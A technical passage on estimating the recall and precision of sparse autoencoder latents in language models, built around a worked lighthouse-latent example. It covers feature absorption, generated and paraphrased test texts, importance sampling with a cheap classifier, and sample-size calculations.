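An interval from 2% to 100% reflects the researcher's uncertainty about recall, and it would be the same for a latent that detects every lighthouse. Some latents do have low recall, though, and sampling the corpus more carefully wouldn't raise it.

Tian and colleagues found such latents by having a language model write ten new texts for each latent, similar to those that activate it. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate their latent with its real examples, and called 79% "indistinguishable" and only one unrelated. They called 83% of the texts that did activate their latent indistinguishable, so bad writing by the language model doesn't explain the failures.

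Ten texts give a rough score for any single latent. A latent that responds to 70% of such texts would still be active on five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It would be active on two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the 23.

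## Samples built around the concept

Almost all randomly sampled contexts lack the concept. A researcher can instead start from contexts that contain it and count how many activate the latent. In a random sample of 100 of the corpus's 1,000 lighthouse contexts, the latent would be active on about 60, so the researcher could report a recall of roughly 60% without searching the 9,998,000 inactive contexts for missed instances.

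Researchers can't get a sample of a concept's occurrences without first searching the corpus, so they build a concept-targeted sample in other ways. They can use a program to select contexts that match a rule or pattern, have a language model write new ones, or use synthetic data, in which they know where every concept occurs.

### Concepts that a rule can find

A program can easily find every instance of some concepts in a corpus, such as Arabic script, an exact phrase, or words that begin with a given letter. Measuring recall for these concepts requires neither a judge nor a sample, because the program can count how many of the instances activate the latent.

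Anthropic's earlier work on a small model concentrated on concepts tied to particular tokens, including Arabic script and DNA sequences. Templeton and colleagues explain that the team calculated how likely a concept's tokens were, relative to the rest of the vocabulary, when the latent was active. This method doesn't extend to abstract concepts, so the team needed others for Claude 3 Sonnet.

A rule may also cover only part of a concept. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 lighthouse contexts contain the word "lighthouse", and the latent is active on 450 of those 500. The other 500 describe a keeper climbing to the lamp or a beam crossing the bay without using the word, and the latent is active on 150 of them. A string search for "lighthouse" gives a recall of 90%, which is correct for contexts containing the word, but the latent's recall across all 1,000 contexts is only 60%.

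Rules also mislabel text. Templeton and colleagues estimated how common various concepts were in the training data by searching for each name with a space on either side, so the count for the element lead included other uses of the word. A test based on that search would wrongly record a miss if a latent for the metal stayed at zero on "lead the way".

For a concept like sentiment, labelled datasets can take the place of a rule. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification datasets and tested how well the best single latent could predict each dataset's labels. They note that this approach relies on strong assumptions about which concepts an autoencoder should contain.

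### Feature absorption

First letters make a good test because the correct answer is indisputable. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used them to measure how often a narrower latent fires in place of a letter's latent on words that start with that letter. They studied Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

The training objective encourages absorption. Suppose the language model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions, and the word "short" has one unit of each. The autoencoder can reconstruct this perfectly with two active latents, one for each direction, or with a single latent whose direction is the sum of the two. In the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, each active latent adds a penalty proportional to its activation times the length of its direction. The penalty is 1 + 1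 = 2 for the pair and √2, or about 1.41, for the single latent. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the single latent, and the latent for S-words stays at zero on "short". The latent for S-words remains useful for S-words that have no latent of their own.

Training also favors absorption in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents per token, because absorption frees a place for another latent. Absorption can also affect concepts unrelated to spelling. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent for mathematics that doesn't activate on algebra because a latent for algebra activates instead.

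*A is for Absorption* distinguishes absorption from feature splitting, where several latents in a large autoencoder share what one latent covers in a smaller one. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise a token's first letter from only k latents. When k went from 1 to 2, the F1 score for L jumped, which indicates that two latents share the letter, while the score for N hardly changed. The researchers calculated the absorption rate only after finding the latents that share each letter. The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents per token.

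Because absorption removes whole words, the recall estimate depends heavily on whether each distinct word is counted once or every time it occurs. A latent that is active on 990 of the 1,000 distinct S-words in a dictionary has 99% recall on that list. If the ten exceptions are words like "she", "so" and "said", they could make up 30% of the S-words in running text, and recall there would be 70%. Common words are also the most likely exceptions, because an autoencoder is more likely to have a separate latent for something common. Templeton and colleagues found this tendency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

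### Patterns fitted to the latent

Gao and colleagues build token patterns from a latent's own examples, using an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G). The method starts with up to 16 randomly chosen sequences that activate the latent. For each one, it finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then replaces tokens with padding, and any token whose replacement makes no difference becomes a wildcard. Finally, it adds padding at the start to test whether the position in the text matters.

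A program can then search any amount of text for the patterns. Recall is the share of matches that activate the latent. Precision is the share of sequences that match a pattern among another 16 that activate the latent.

This method does not suit every latent. For one latent, the researchers report a recall of only 6% and a precision of 5%. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active had over 1.5 times the precision of an older design, with only slightly lower recall. The researchers take this as evidence that the newer autoencoders have fewer spurious activations.

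N2G can't reveal absorption, however. If the latent for S-words doesn't activate on "she", none of the 16 active examples will be selected because of "she", and no pattern will include it. The latent will be active on nearly every match, so recall will look close to perfect. Precision will be low, but only because the 16 examples leave out most of the S-words that do activate the latent. Recall against N2G patterns measures how predictable the latent is from a few tokens, not how much of a human concept it covers.

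### Text written by a language model

Tian and colleagues also start from active examples but use a language model to generalise from them. For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts, the 10 strongest and 5 drawn in proportion to activation, and marked the activating tokens. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The researchers define the latent's sensitivity as the share of these ten texts that activate it.

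The prompt contained no label. In early experiments, adding an automatically generated label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many labels were too general or imprecise. Without a label in the prompt, a wrong label also can't lower the score. In effect, the study measures recall for whatever concept the 15 excerpts share.

The main test used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents sampled, 2,061 remained after the study filtered out rare latents and latents that fail on trimmed text. Most scored well, but 82 interpretable latents failed to activate on at least half of their new texts. Sensitivity correlated weakly with interpretability (0.24) and almost not at all with how often a latent was active (−0.06).

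The human ratings described earlier make it unlikely that unsuitable texts explain the low scores. The annotators didn't know where each text came from, and they rated all 16 texts written for some other latent as unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't approving everything.

The new texts weren't copies either. They shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real examples of the same latent.

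The format accounts for some failures. In about 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that was supposed to activate the latent, and these texts failed more often. Eight of the highly interpretable latents did not activate on any of their ten texts, and the researchers suspect that for three of these latents the texts began too abruptly.

Average sensitivity fell with width, from 92–94% in autoencoders with 65,000 latents to 85–87% in those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents were active, and it also appeared in smaller autoencoders of seven designs. At a given width, autoencoders with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity. Absorption would produce both trends, since it is more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents, but the researchers didn't test whether it was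 the cause.

### Paraphrases

A stricter approach keeps the meaning of a text and changes only the wording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o paraphrase short passages and checked the results by hand. They measured how often a latent that was active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. They averaged GPT-2's activations over each passage before applying the autoencoder, so a latent could be active on one token and still count as inactive on the passage.

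The main autoencoders, like those of Gao and colleagues, keep only the k highest-scoring latents. Latents that were active on at least half of the inputs nearly always stayed active when the input was paraphrased. Rare latents, defined as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time in an autoencoder with 3,072 latents and k = 32, and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 latents and k = 128.

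To find out which change mattered, the researchers varied width and k separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival of rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the width made a difference of at most two points. They attribute the losses to the top-k cutoff, because a latent that barely makes the top k can drop out when a rewording slightly raises another latent's score. Among the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

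This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowers sensitivity and that more active latents raise it. The two studies average over different latents, and the "rare" group changes with k. With 12,288 latents, the average latent is active on at most 0.26% of inputs when k is 32 and 1.04% when k is 128, so the range from 0.5% to 5% covers different latents in each case. Averaging over the passage may matter too. Survival rates also differ greatly between models, with latents in the same range surviving 93% to 99% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

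Survival under paraphrase doesn't measure recall, because the test starts only from texts that already activate the latent. For the lighthouse latent, the originals would come from its 2,000 active contexts, 1,400 of which have no lighthouse. If a paraphrase of a foghorn passage no longer activates the latent, the score goes down even though the latent's inactivity now matches its label. The originals would never include the 400 instances the latent misses, so it could stay active on every paraphrase and still have a recall of 60%.

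Some latents are meant to respond to particular words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can remove the detail such a latent detects.

### Synthetic data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark uses artificial features instead of text. It has 16,384 of them, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For every sample, a program selects which features are present, gives each a random strength and adds them up. The autoencoder receives the sum as if it were a language model's activations. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a narrow feature can appear only together with a broader one, an arrangement that encourages absorption.

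The program records which features are present, so all four cells of the two-by-two table are known without anyone having to judge the samples. The researchers pair each latent with the feature whose direction is closest. They calculate precision and recall over samples in their natural proportions, so they don't have to correct for a balanced sample.

Even here, the best autoencoder design reached an average F1 of only about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, with a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 96.8%, so the information was available. Autoencoders with more active latents had higher recall and lower precision, which fits the results of Tian and colleagues better than those of the paraphrase study.

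Researchers can't infer the recall of a latent in a real model from these figures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the data so that every feature is a direction, which may not be true of every concept in a language model, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" they haven't thought to simulate. Their rarest features appear in about one sample in 2,000, five times as often as lighthouses in the running example. The data are better suited to comparing autoencoders. They could also be used to test a sampling design, because the researcher could compare the design's estimate with the true recall.

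### Explicit and implicit mentions

Recall measured on a concept-targeted sample is recall for that collection. If a share s_g of the collection belongs to kind g, and the latent is active on a share r_g of that kind, then

measured recall = Σ s_g × r_g

For the lighthouse latent, r is 90% for contexts that use the word and 30% for those that don't. The measured recall therefore depends on the mix:

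| Share of the collection that uses the word "lighthouse" | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 50% (as in the corpus) | 60% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 0% | 30% |

A larger collection with the same mix gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong value. A language model asked for passages about lighthouses will probably use the word "lighthouse" in nearly all of them, so the result is likely to be near the top of the table. If a researcher specifically asks for indirect descriptions, the result will be near the bottom.

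The paraphrase study gives an example of how much the collection matters. In the same autoencoders, with 12,288 latents each, 58.5% of rare latents stayed active on one set of paraphrases and 46.7% on another. The first set had 148 pairs, so part of the gap may be chance.

Templeton and colleagues cited the difficulty of "generating text related to a concept in an unbiased fashion" as a reason for not measuring sensitivity systematically. Instead, they did a basic check of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The latent was strongly active every time and had the highest average activation of any latent. This is good evidence that the latent works across languages, but weak evidence that it detects passing references, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article mentions its subject about as explicitly as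 possible.

Text optimised to activate a latent is an extreme case. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write text that matches a given direction in another model's activations. They tested it on 512 latents, and for 89% of them, at least one of eight texts activated the latent. That success rate does not measure recall, because the training rewarded activation.

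Their other results show that such a collection leaves out much of what activates the latent. Eight optimised texts included an estimated 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for the eight corpus texts that activated the latent most strongly. Labels based on the optimised texts covered only 38% of other contexts that activated the latent, compared with 71% for labels based on corpus text. Texts written by an ordinary language model that had read 16 corpus examples scored 3.4 on the same estimate of variety, which is encouraging for the method of Tian and colleagues.

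If the researcher knows the recall for each kind of mention, reading active contexts can help correct the mix. Of the 600 active lighthouse contexts, 150 don't use the word. If the latent is active on 30% of newly written indirect descriptions, the corpus should contain 150 / 0.3 = 500 such contexts. A string search finds another 500 that use the word, so the total is 1,000 and recall is 60%. This estimate is right only if the new descriptions are as easy for the latent to detect as the real ones. If the latent is active on 10% of the indirect mentions in the corpus, there must be 1,500 of them, and recall is 30%.

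### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

When a label determines which texts enter the collection, it also affects the result. If the lighthouse latent's label were "coastal navigation", a language model would also write about tides, charts and harbour pilots. Most of those texts would probably not activate the latent, so its measured recall would fall.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that many latents may represent something more specific than their top examples indicate, and would then respond unreliably to text chosen to match their labels. They expect this problem to be worse for more abstract concepts. Their code-error latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. They didn't establish that it covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many other latents cover particular kinds. Low recall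 on a varied collection of bugs could therefore mean that the latent is unreliable or that "code error" is too broad a name for it.

Labels that are too narrow have the opposite effect. Suppose a neuron is active on all cats and its label is "black cat". An image generator given that label will produce black cats, the neuron will be active on every one, and recall will be 100%. The collection won't include the other cats that activate the neuron.

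Oikarinen and colleagues raise this as a general objection to evaluations based on generated inputs. The evaluator knows that the inputs generated for a concept contain it, but not which other inputs do, so the concept labels are "inherently incomplete". According to the paper, this restricts the evaluator to metrics that favour overly specific labels. A separate estimate of precision from active contexts would reveal that the "black cat" label is too specific, because most of the active images would show cats of other colours.

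### Why precision needs more information

A collection of lighthouse texts contains no false alarms, so it can't give precision. Adding texts without lighthouses doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher has again chosen the proportions. Write r for recall, π for prevalence and a for the false-alarm rate, the share of concept-free contexts that activate the latent. Then

precision = r × π / (r × π + a × (1 − π))

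For the lighthouse latent, r is 60%, π is 0.01% and a is 0.014%, which gives a precision of 30%. Suppose a language model writes 100 passages about lighthouses and 100 about unrelated things. The latent is active on about 60 of the first set and almost certainly none of the second, so the apparent precision is 100%. If the second set is instead about harbours and foghorns, and ten of its passages activate the latent, the apparent precision is 60 / 70, or 86%. Neither figure measures how often an active context in the corpus mentions a lighthouse.

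It is simpler to estimate precision from active contexts and use the concept-targeted sample only for recall. Prevalence can then be calculated as precision × firing rate / recall. But any bias in the collected texts can distort recall, and therefore prevalence. If nine in ten of those texts use the word "lighthouse" and recall comes out at 84%, the researcher will conclude that the corpus has about 714 lighthouse contexts instead of 1,000.

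### Latents that the tests leave out

In 2 million tokens, the lighthouse latent would be active in about 12 32-token contexts, so it would usually fall short of the 15 that Tian and colleagues required. Their filters removed a larger share of latents in wider autoencoders, from 51% in those with 65,000 latents to 79% in those with a million.

Requiring latents to stay active on trimmed excerpts also raises their average sensitivity. Across 112 smaller autoencoders, the study reports an average of 83% before applying this requirement and 98% after. Some of the latents that failed may be reliable with more context, so 83% isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Sensitivity declined with width at every cutoff the researchers tried, but the averages describe latents that work on short texts.

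The paraphrase study leaves out even more. Of the 12,288 latents in its autoencoder, 11,892 were active at least once, but only 3,134 were active often enough to be included in the averages. The lighthouse latent, with a firing rate of 0.02%, would have to fire at least 25 times as often to qualify for the study's "rare" group.

The excluded latents may behave differently. The text generator of De Schamphelaere and colleagues never activated 6.5% of the 512 latents in 64 attempts. Its failures were concentrated among rare latents and those that depend on position, such as latents for lists and tables. An ordinary language model could write text that activated such latents when given corpus examples first. A generator's failure therefore doesn't prove low recall, but it does mean that generated collections are least dependable for the latents about which the other methods also have the least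 data.

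## Weighted samples guided by a cheap classifier

A researcher can avoid the bias of a concept-targeted sample by drawing every context from the corpus itself, with a known probability that is higher for contexts likely to contain a lighthouse. Dividing each sampled context's contribution to the estimate by its probability corrects for the oversampling. This method is called importance sampling. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube uses it to estimate the share of videos that violate its community standards.

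### Dividing by the probability

The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every context in the corpus with a guide that takes little compute, such as a keyword search, a small classifier, or the similarity between the context's embedding and the label's.
2. Turn each score into a selection probability π, the chance that the context ends up in the sample. Every π must be above zero.
3. Draw the sample and have the judge read it without seeing the scores or the activations.
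4. Divide each verdict y (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not) by the context's π, and add up the results.

The sum in step 4 is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952:

estimated number of contexts with the concept = Σ (y / π)

A lighthouse context with a π of 0.05 appears in one sample out of 20. When it does, it gets a sampling weight of 1/π and counts as 20 contexts, so it contributes 1 on average. The same holds for any other π above zero. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (Ghojogh et al., 2020) gives the general proof that the estimator is unbiased.

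To get precision and recall, the researcher calculates the sum separately for active and inactive contexts:

- A = Σ (y / π) over the sampled active contexts, which estimates the 600 lighthouse contexts where the latent is active
- M = Σ (y / π) over the sampled inactive contexts, which estimates the 400 missed instances
- precision = A / number of active contexts
- recall = A / (A + M)

If the researcher hasn't counted the active contexts, Σ (1 / π) over those in the sample estimates how many there are in total. If the researcher samples with replacement, so that the same context can come up twice, π becomes the number of draws times the context's chance of selection on each draw.

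The estimates of A and M are unbiased, but the recall estimate is a ratio, so it is still biased in small samples. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, prove that the error disappears as the sample grows, provided that every relevant context can be drawn and the weights don't vary too much. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) uses the same estimator to measure the precision, recall and average precision of search engines.

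### Two strata of inactive contexts

The simplest classifier sorts contexts into those likely and unlikely to contain the concept. Suppose it picks out as likely 20,000 of the contexts where the lighthouse latent is inactive, and these contain 360 of the 400 missed instances. The researcher judges 1,000 of the picked contexts and 1,000 of the other inactive ones, and already knows that 600 contexts where the latent is active contain lighthouses.

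| Inactive contexts | Number | Missed instances | Judged | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the classifier | 20,000 | 360 | 1,000 | 18 | 20 |
| All others | 9,978,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 9,978 |

The researcher will probably find about 18 lighthouses among the picked contexts and none among the others. This gives an estimate of 18 × 20 = 360 missed instances and a recall of 600 / 960, or 62.5%, which is close to the true 60%. A uniform sample of 2,000 inactive contexts would contain no lighthouse 92% of the time, and the estimated recall would then be 100%.

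The 18 finds also put an upper limit on recall. The estimated number of missed instances based on them has a standard error of about 82, so the picked contexts probably contain at least 200 missed instances. Recall therefore can't be much above 75%, whatever the other contexts contain.

The lower limit on recall barely changes, because finding nothing in 1,000 of the other contexts is still consistent, by the rule of three, with about 30,000 missed instances there. That many would make recall 2%. About one in 250 such samples will include one of the 40 lighthouses the classifier did not flag. Finding one adds 9,978 to the estimated number of missed instances and cuts estimated recall from 62.5% to 5.5%.

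The usual estimate of 62.5% is accurate only because the classifier is good. A worse classifier might pick 20,000 contexts that contain only 100 of the missed instances. The researcher would then find about five lighthouses in the sample from those contexts and, 97% of the time, none in the sample from the rest. In that case, estimated recall would be 86%, and the researcher could not tell from the sample that this was too high. The researcher therefore also needs to know the classifier's recall, which is as hard to measure as the latent's.

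The usual error bars don't reveal the problem either. For a stratified sample, Ghojogh and colleagues' variance formula, rewritten for a total, is

variance of M = Σ N_h² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h

where stratum h has N_h contexts, of which the researcher judges n_h, and p_h is the share that contain the concept. With the true shares, the standard error of M is 637, and the 40 overlooked lighthouses account for 98% of the variance. But a researcher who finds none of them will set p_h to zero for that stratum and report a standard error of 82. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, who work at the self-driving car company Waymo, also single out the combination of rare events and complex sampling as a challenge for measuring uncertainty.

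### How strongly to favour likely contexts

Most guides give a score instead of a yes or no. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) found in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* that sampling in proportion to this score is usually no better than uniform sampling. They were looking for rare events in large datasets, such as hummingbirds in about nine months of video, and used a small model to decide which frames a person should check.

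If a classifier's score a equals the probability that a context contains the concept, and q is the probability that a given draw selects that context, then the variance of the estimated total depends on the sum of a / q over all contexts. Sampling with q proportional to a gives exactly the same sum as uniform sampling, because likely contexts contribute less and unlikely ones contribute more. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of a.

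The two strata of inactive lighthouse contexts show the effect. Here the score is each stratum's true share of lighthouses, 1.8% for the picked contexts and 0.0004% for the others:

| How the researcher spreads 2,000 judgements | Picked contexts | Other contexts | Standard error of missed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 4 | 1,996 | 1,414 |
| In proportion to the score | 1,800 | 200 | 1,414 |
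| Equally between the strata | 1,000 | 1,000 | 637 |
| In proportion to the square root of the score | 237 | 1,763 | 506 |

Sampling in proportion to the score would find about 32 lighthouses, more than in any other row, but each of the 200 judgements on the other contexts would represent almost 50,000 of them. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the score puts most of the judgements on contexts that score near zero. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), a survey, repeats the recommendation, provided the scores are sharp and match the true probabilities.

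The best sampling distribution also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula from earlier work by Sawade and colleagues that covers precision, recall and the F-scores in between. For precision, the formula gives inactive contexts zero probability because they don't affect precision. For recall, it samples active contexts in proportion to (1 − R) × √a and inactive ones in proportion to R × √a, where R is the recall. With the lighthouse numbers, about 3% of judgements would go to active contexts, 12% to the picked inactive ones and 85% to the rest.

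The formula requires R and a, which are unknown in advance, so Poms and colleagues work in rounds, using the labels from each round to correct the scores and choose the next batch. They estimated the F1 of image classifiers for rare categories with a variance of 0.005 from as few as 100 labels, and needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. But they sampled only from the highest-scoring images, and acknowledge that this can undersample the classifier's misses. They accept a slight bias because the variance falls by much more. This trade-off is less suitable for estimating a latent's recall, because every missed instance outside the sampled range inflates the estimate.

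Marchant and Rubinstein also update their sampling as labels arrive. They tested their method on seven datasets, including one with 3,381 negatives for every positive. On a dataset with 1,075 negatives per positive, uniform sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the guided methods when estimating F1. On a balanced dataset, uniform sampling was competitive. The lighthouse latent's missed instances are about seven times as rare as the positives in their most unbalanced dataset, so a good classifier could help more with this latent, but a poor one would make the estimate depend more on chance.

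### The crowdsourcing study

Oikarinen and colleagues applied importance sampling to neuron labels in their study of crowdsourced evaluation. They estimated the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept across all images, rather than precision or recall. Correlation was one of the five metrics that passed their missing-labels and extra-labels tests.

The correlation is an average over images. Each image contributes the product of two standardised numbers, its activation z_a and its concept value z_c, where standardising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In theory, the variance is lowest when an image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of that product. The concept value isn't known until someone has looked at the image, so Oikarinen and colleagues replaced it with a prediction from SigLIP, a model that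 scores how well an image matches a phrase:

chance of selection ∝ | z_a × z_SigLIP + 0.001 |

The added 0.001 keeps every image's chance of being sampled above zero. After the raters judged the sample, the researchers weighted each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual sampling probability. They used these weights to estimate the concept's mean and standard deviation, as well as the correlation.

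Two tests of SigLIP-guided sampling used neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and labels whose true correlation could be calculated from ImageNet's annotations. The first test used simulated raters. In the second, Mechanical Turk workers checked images for five neurons with clear concepts, with nine workers judging each of 300 images. In both tests, SigLIP-guided sampling reached a similar error to uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer images.

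The researchers also tried a guide based only on the neuron's activation, with the chance of selection proportional to z_a² plus a small constant. It did worse than the SigLIP guide but much better than uniform sampling, and they recommend it when no low-compute predictor of the concept is available. This guide wouldn't help find a latent's missed instances, because the latent's activation is zero on every inactive context and so can't rank those contexts.

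#### Combining the ratings

The Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so the researchers compared ways of combining several answers about the same image. The usual methods are to average them or take a majority vote. Their alternative uses Bayes' rule. If k out of m raters say yes, each rater errs with probability η, and the prior probability of the concept is b, then

P(concept | ratings) = b × L₁ / [b × L₁ + (1 − b) × L₀]

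L₁ = (1 − η)^k × η^(m − k)

L₀ = η^k × (1 − η)^(m − k)

L₁ is the probability of the answers if the concept is present, and L₀ is their probability if it is absent. The researchers tried two priors: 1% for every image, and the SigLIP score, kept between 0.1% and 99.9%.

With η at 13%, two yes votes multiply the odds by about 45. An image with a 1% prior then has a 31% chance of containing the concept, while an image with a 50% prior has a 98% chance. A majority vote would give both images the same label.

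The SigLIP prior reached a similar error at about a fifth of the cost of the other methods. The 1% prior did about as well as a majority vote, so nearly all of this saving came from SigLIP's information about the images rather than from Bayes' rule itself. The formula assumes that raters make errors independently and equally often on every image. If two raters both mistook a foghorn station for a lighthouse, it would treat their agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

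Together, the two methods cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The main study covered 100 neurons from each of two vision models, with labels from five methods, for a total of 1,000 neuron–label pairs. Two raters judged 90 images for each pair, which cost $720 in total instead of an estimated $108,000. Based on the Mechanical Turk test, the researchers expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 12% with the SigLIP prior and 16% with the 1% prior.

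The SigLIP prior makes the estimates depend on SigLIP's outputs, and sampling weights can't correct that. For one of the two models, the best labelling method's average correlation was 0.15 under the 1% prior and 0.24 under the SigLIP prior. That method had used SigLIP to choose its labels, so the SigLIP prior could have favoured it. It also came first under the 1% prior on both models, so the ranking is easier to trust than the scores.

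#### From correlation to recall

The study tested neurons in vision models and estimated correlation, so it doesn't show that 90 contexts, or 30 times fewer than uniform sampling requires, would be enough to estimate the recall of a language-model latent.

The study's sampling distribution doesn't carry over to recall. Suppose the lighthouse latent's activation is either 0 or 1 and the guide recognises every lighthouse. The product of standardised values is then about 7,070 for a lighthouse context where the latent is active, but −1.4 for a missed instance, where the latent is inactive. Under the study's formula, 99.7% of draws would land on active lighthouse contexts and about one in 7,500 on a missed instance. This suits correlation, which depends mostly on the active contexts when both the latent and the concept are rare. To estimate recall, the researcher has to choose inactive contexts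 by the guide's score alone.

The Bayesian model transfers more easily, and it shows a second advantage of a guided sample, which is that fewer raters have to agree. If a random context has a 1 in 10,000 prior probability of containing a lighthouse, five raters with a 13% error rate would all have to say yes before a lighthouse became more likely than not. Among the contexts picked by the classifier, where 1.8% contain lighthouses, three unanimous raters would raise the probability of a lighthouse to 85%.

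### A nonzero chance for every context

A string search for "lighthouse" gives every indirect description a score of zero. If the researcher samples only contexts with a positive score, the estimate leaves out these descriptions, which may well be the ones the latent misses too. Kang and colleagues guard against this with defensive mixing, in which 90% of the sampling weight is proportional to the square root of the score and 10% is uniform. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses the same method for database queries, and warns that without it, the sample can entirely miss a group of positives with low scores, biasing the recall estimate.

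With defensive mixing, a poor guide doesn't bias the estimated totals, but it can greatly increase their variance. In a sample of 2,000 inactive contexts, about 200 would be drawn uniformly. If one of those were a lighthouse context that the guide had scored zero, it would count as about 50,000 missed instances. The estimate is right on average because a few samples give totals that are far too high and the rest give totals that are too low.

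Pinterest's system for measuring rule-breaking content has a similar floor. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to each item's risk score before sampling, and assign unscored items a typical score, such as the day's median. Over a year of use, the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

They also simulated what happens when the guide has too much influence. Sampling in proportion to the risk score as well as the number of views made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the original score. This doesn't contradict the square-root rule, because their raw scores weren't probabilities of a violation.

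### A guide that does not depend on the latent

A biased guide harms the estimates most when it misses the same contexts as the latent. Similar latents help to find hard negatives, but they are a risky guide because they may stay at zero on the same indirect mentions. A classifier trained on the language model's activations may miss these mentions too. A separate embedding model or a keyword list is less likely to miss the same contexts as the latent, and a researcher can combine the two by giving each context the higher of its two scores.

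An independent guide also makes the judgements reusable. Whether a context mentions a lighthouse doesn't depend on the latent, so one weighted sample can serve every latent labelled "lighthouses", including those from other autoencoders. Poms and colleagues found that validation sets chosen for one classifier were also efficient for others trained on the same task. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest drawing more of the sample uniformly if the labels will be reused, because a sample tuned to one purpose may contain too few of the examples that matter for another.

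The classifier that guides the sampling should also play no part in the labeling. Dobi and colleagues use the risk score only to choose which items to review, and a language model that doesn't depend on the scoring models labels them. In their simulations, making the scores worse widened the interval by 27% to 63% but left the bias below 0.3%. When they update the scoring model, they calculate the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The two results should agree within their error bars, and a larger gap signals a problem with the sampling.

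### Reporting the weights

Nobody can check or reuse a weighted estimate without the selection probabilities, so Dobi and colleagues store the weight of every sampled item along with the judge's answer and the versions of the model and prompt. Their dashboards also show an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ (weight²)

The effective sample size equals the number of judgements when all the weights are the same, and falls as they become more unequal. For the 1,000 picked and 1,000 other contexts in the lighthouse example, it is about 1,004. A uniform sample of 2,000 would have an effective size of 2,000, yet its standard error is more than twice that of the weighted sample. The formula doesn't take into account where the positives are, so the effective size should be reported with the number of positives, which Dobi and colleagues call the binding quantity for rare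 violations. For recall, the most informative report lists the number of contexts judged, the number of lighthouses found and the weight in each stratum. Readers can then see that the estimate of 62.5% is based on 18 lighthouses with a weight of 20 each, and that none were found among the other contexts, where each would have had a weight of 9,978.

Large weights also magnify the judge's mistakes. A false positive rate of 1% would add about 200 missed instances to the estimate for the picked contexts, but almost 100,000 for the others. Dobi and colleagues flag estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted positives, and send those positives to experts before accepting an unexpected rise. For a latent, someone should reread every positive from the unpicked contexts, since a single one can lower the estimated recall from 62.5% to 5.5%.

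## How many examples a confident estimate needs

Suppose a judge reads n randomly chosen active contexts and finds the concept in a share p̂ of them. The usual 95% margin of error for precision is

margin = 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

To plan a sample, a researcher guesses the true rate p, chooses a margin E and solves for n:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

The lighthouse latent has a precision of 30%, so estimating that precision to within ±10 percentage points takes 81 active contexts, and ±5 points takes 323. Halving the margin of error always takes about four times as many contexts.

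| True rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 30% or 70% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 40% or 60% | 93 | 369 | 2,305 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |

A researcher with no idea of the rate should plan for 50%, which needs the largest sample. These sample sizes assume a very large population. The lighthouse latent has only N = 2,000 active contexts, so dividing its sample size of n = 323 by 1 + (n − 1) / N reduces it to 278.

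### Wilson and exact intervals

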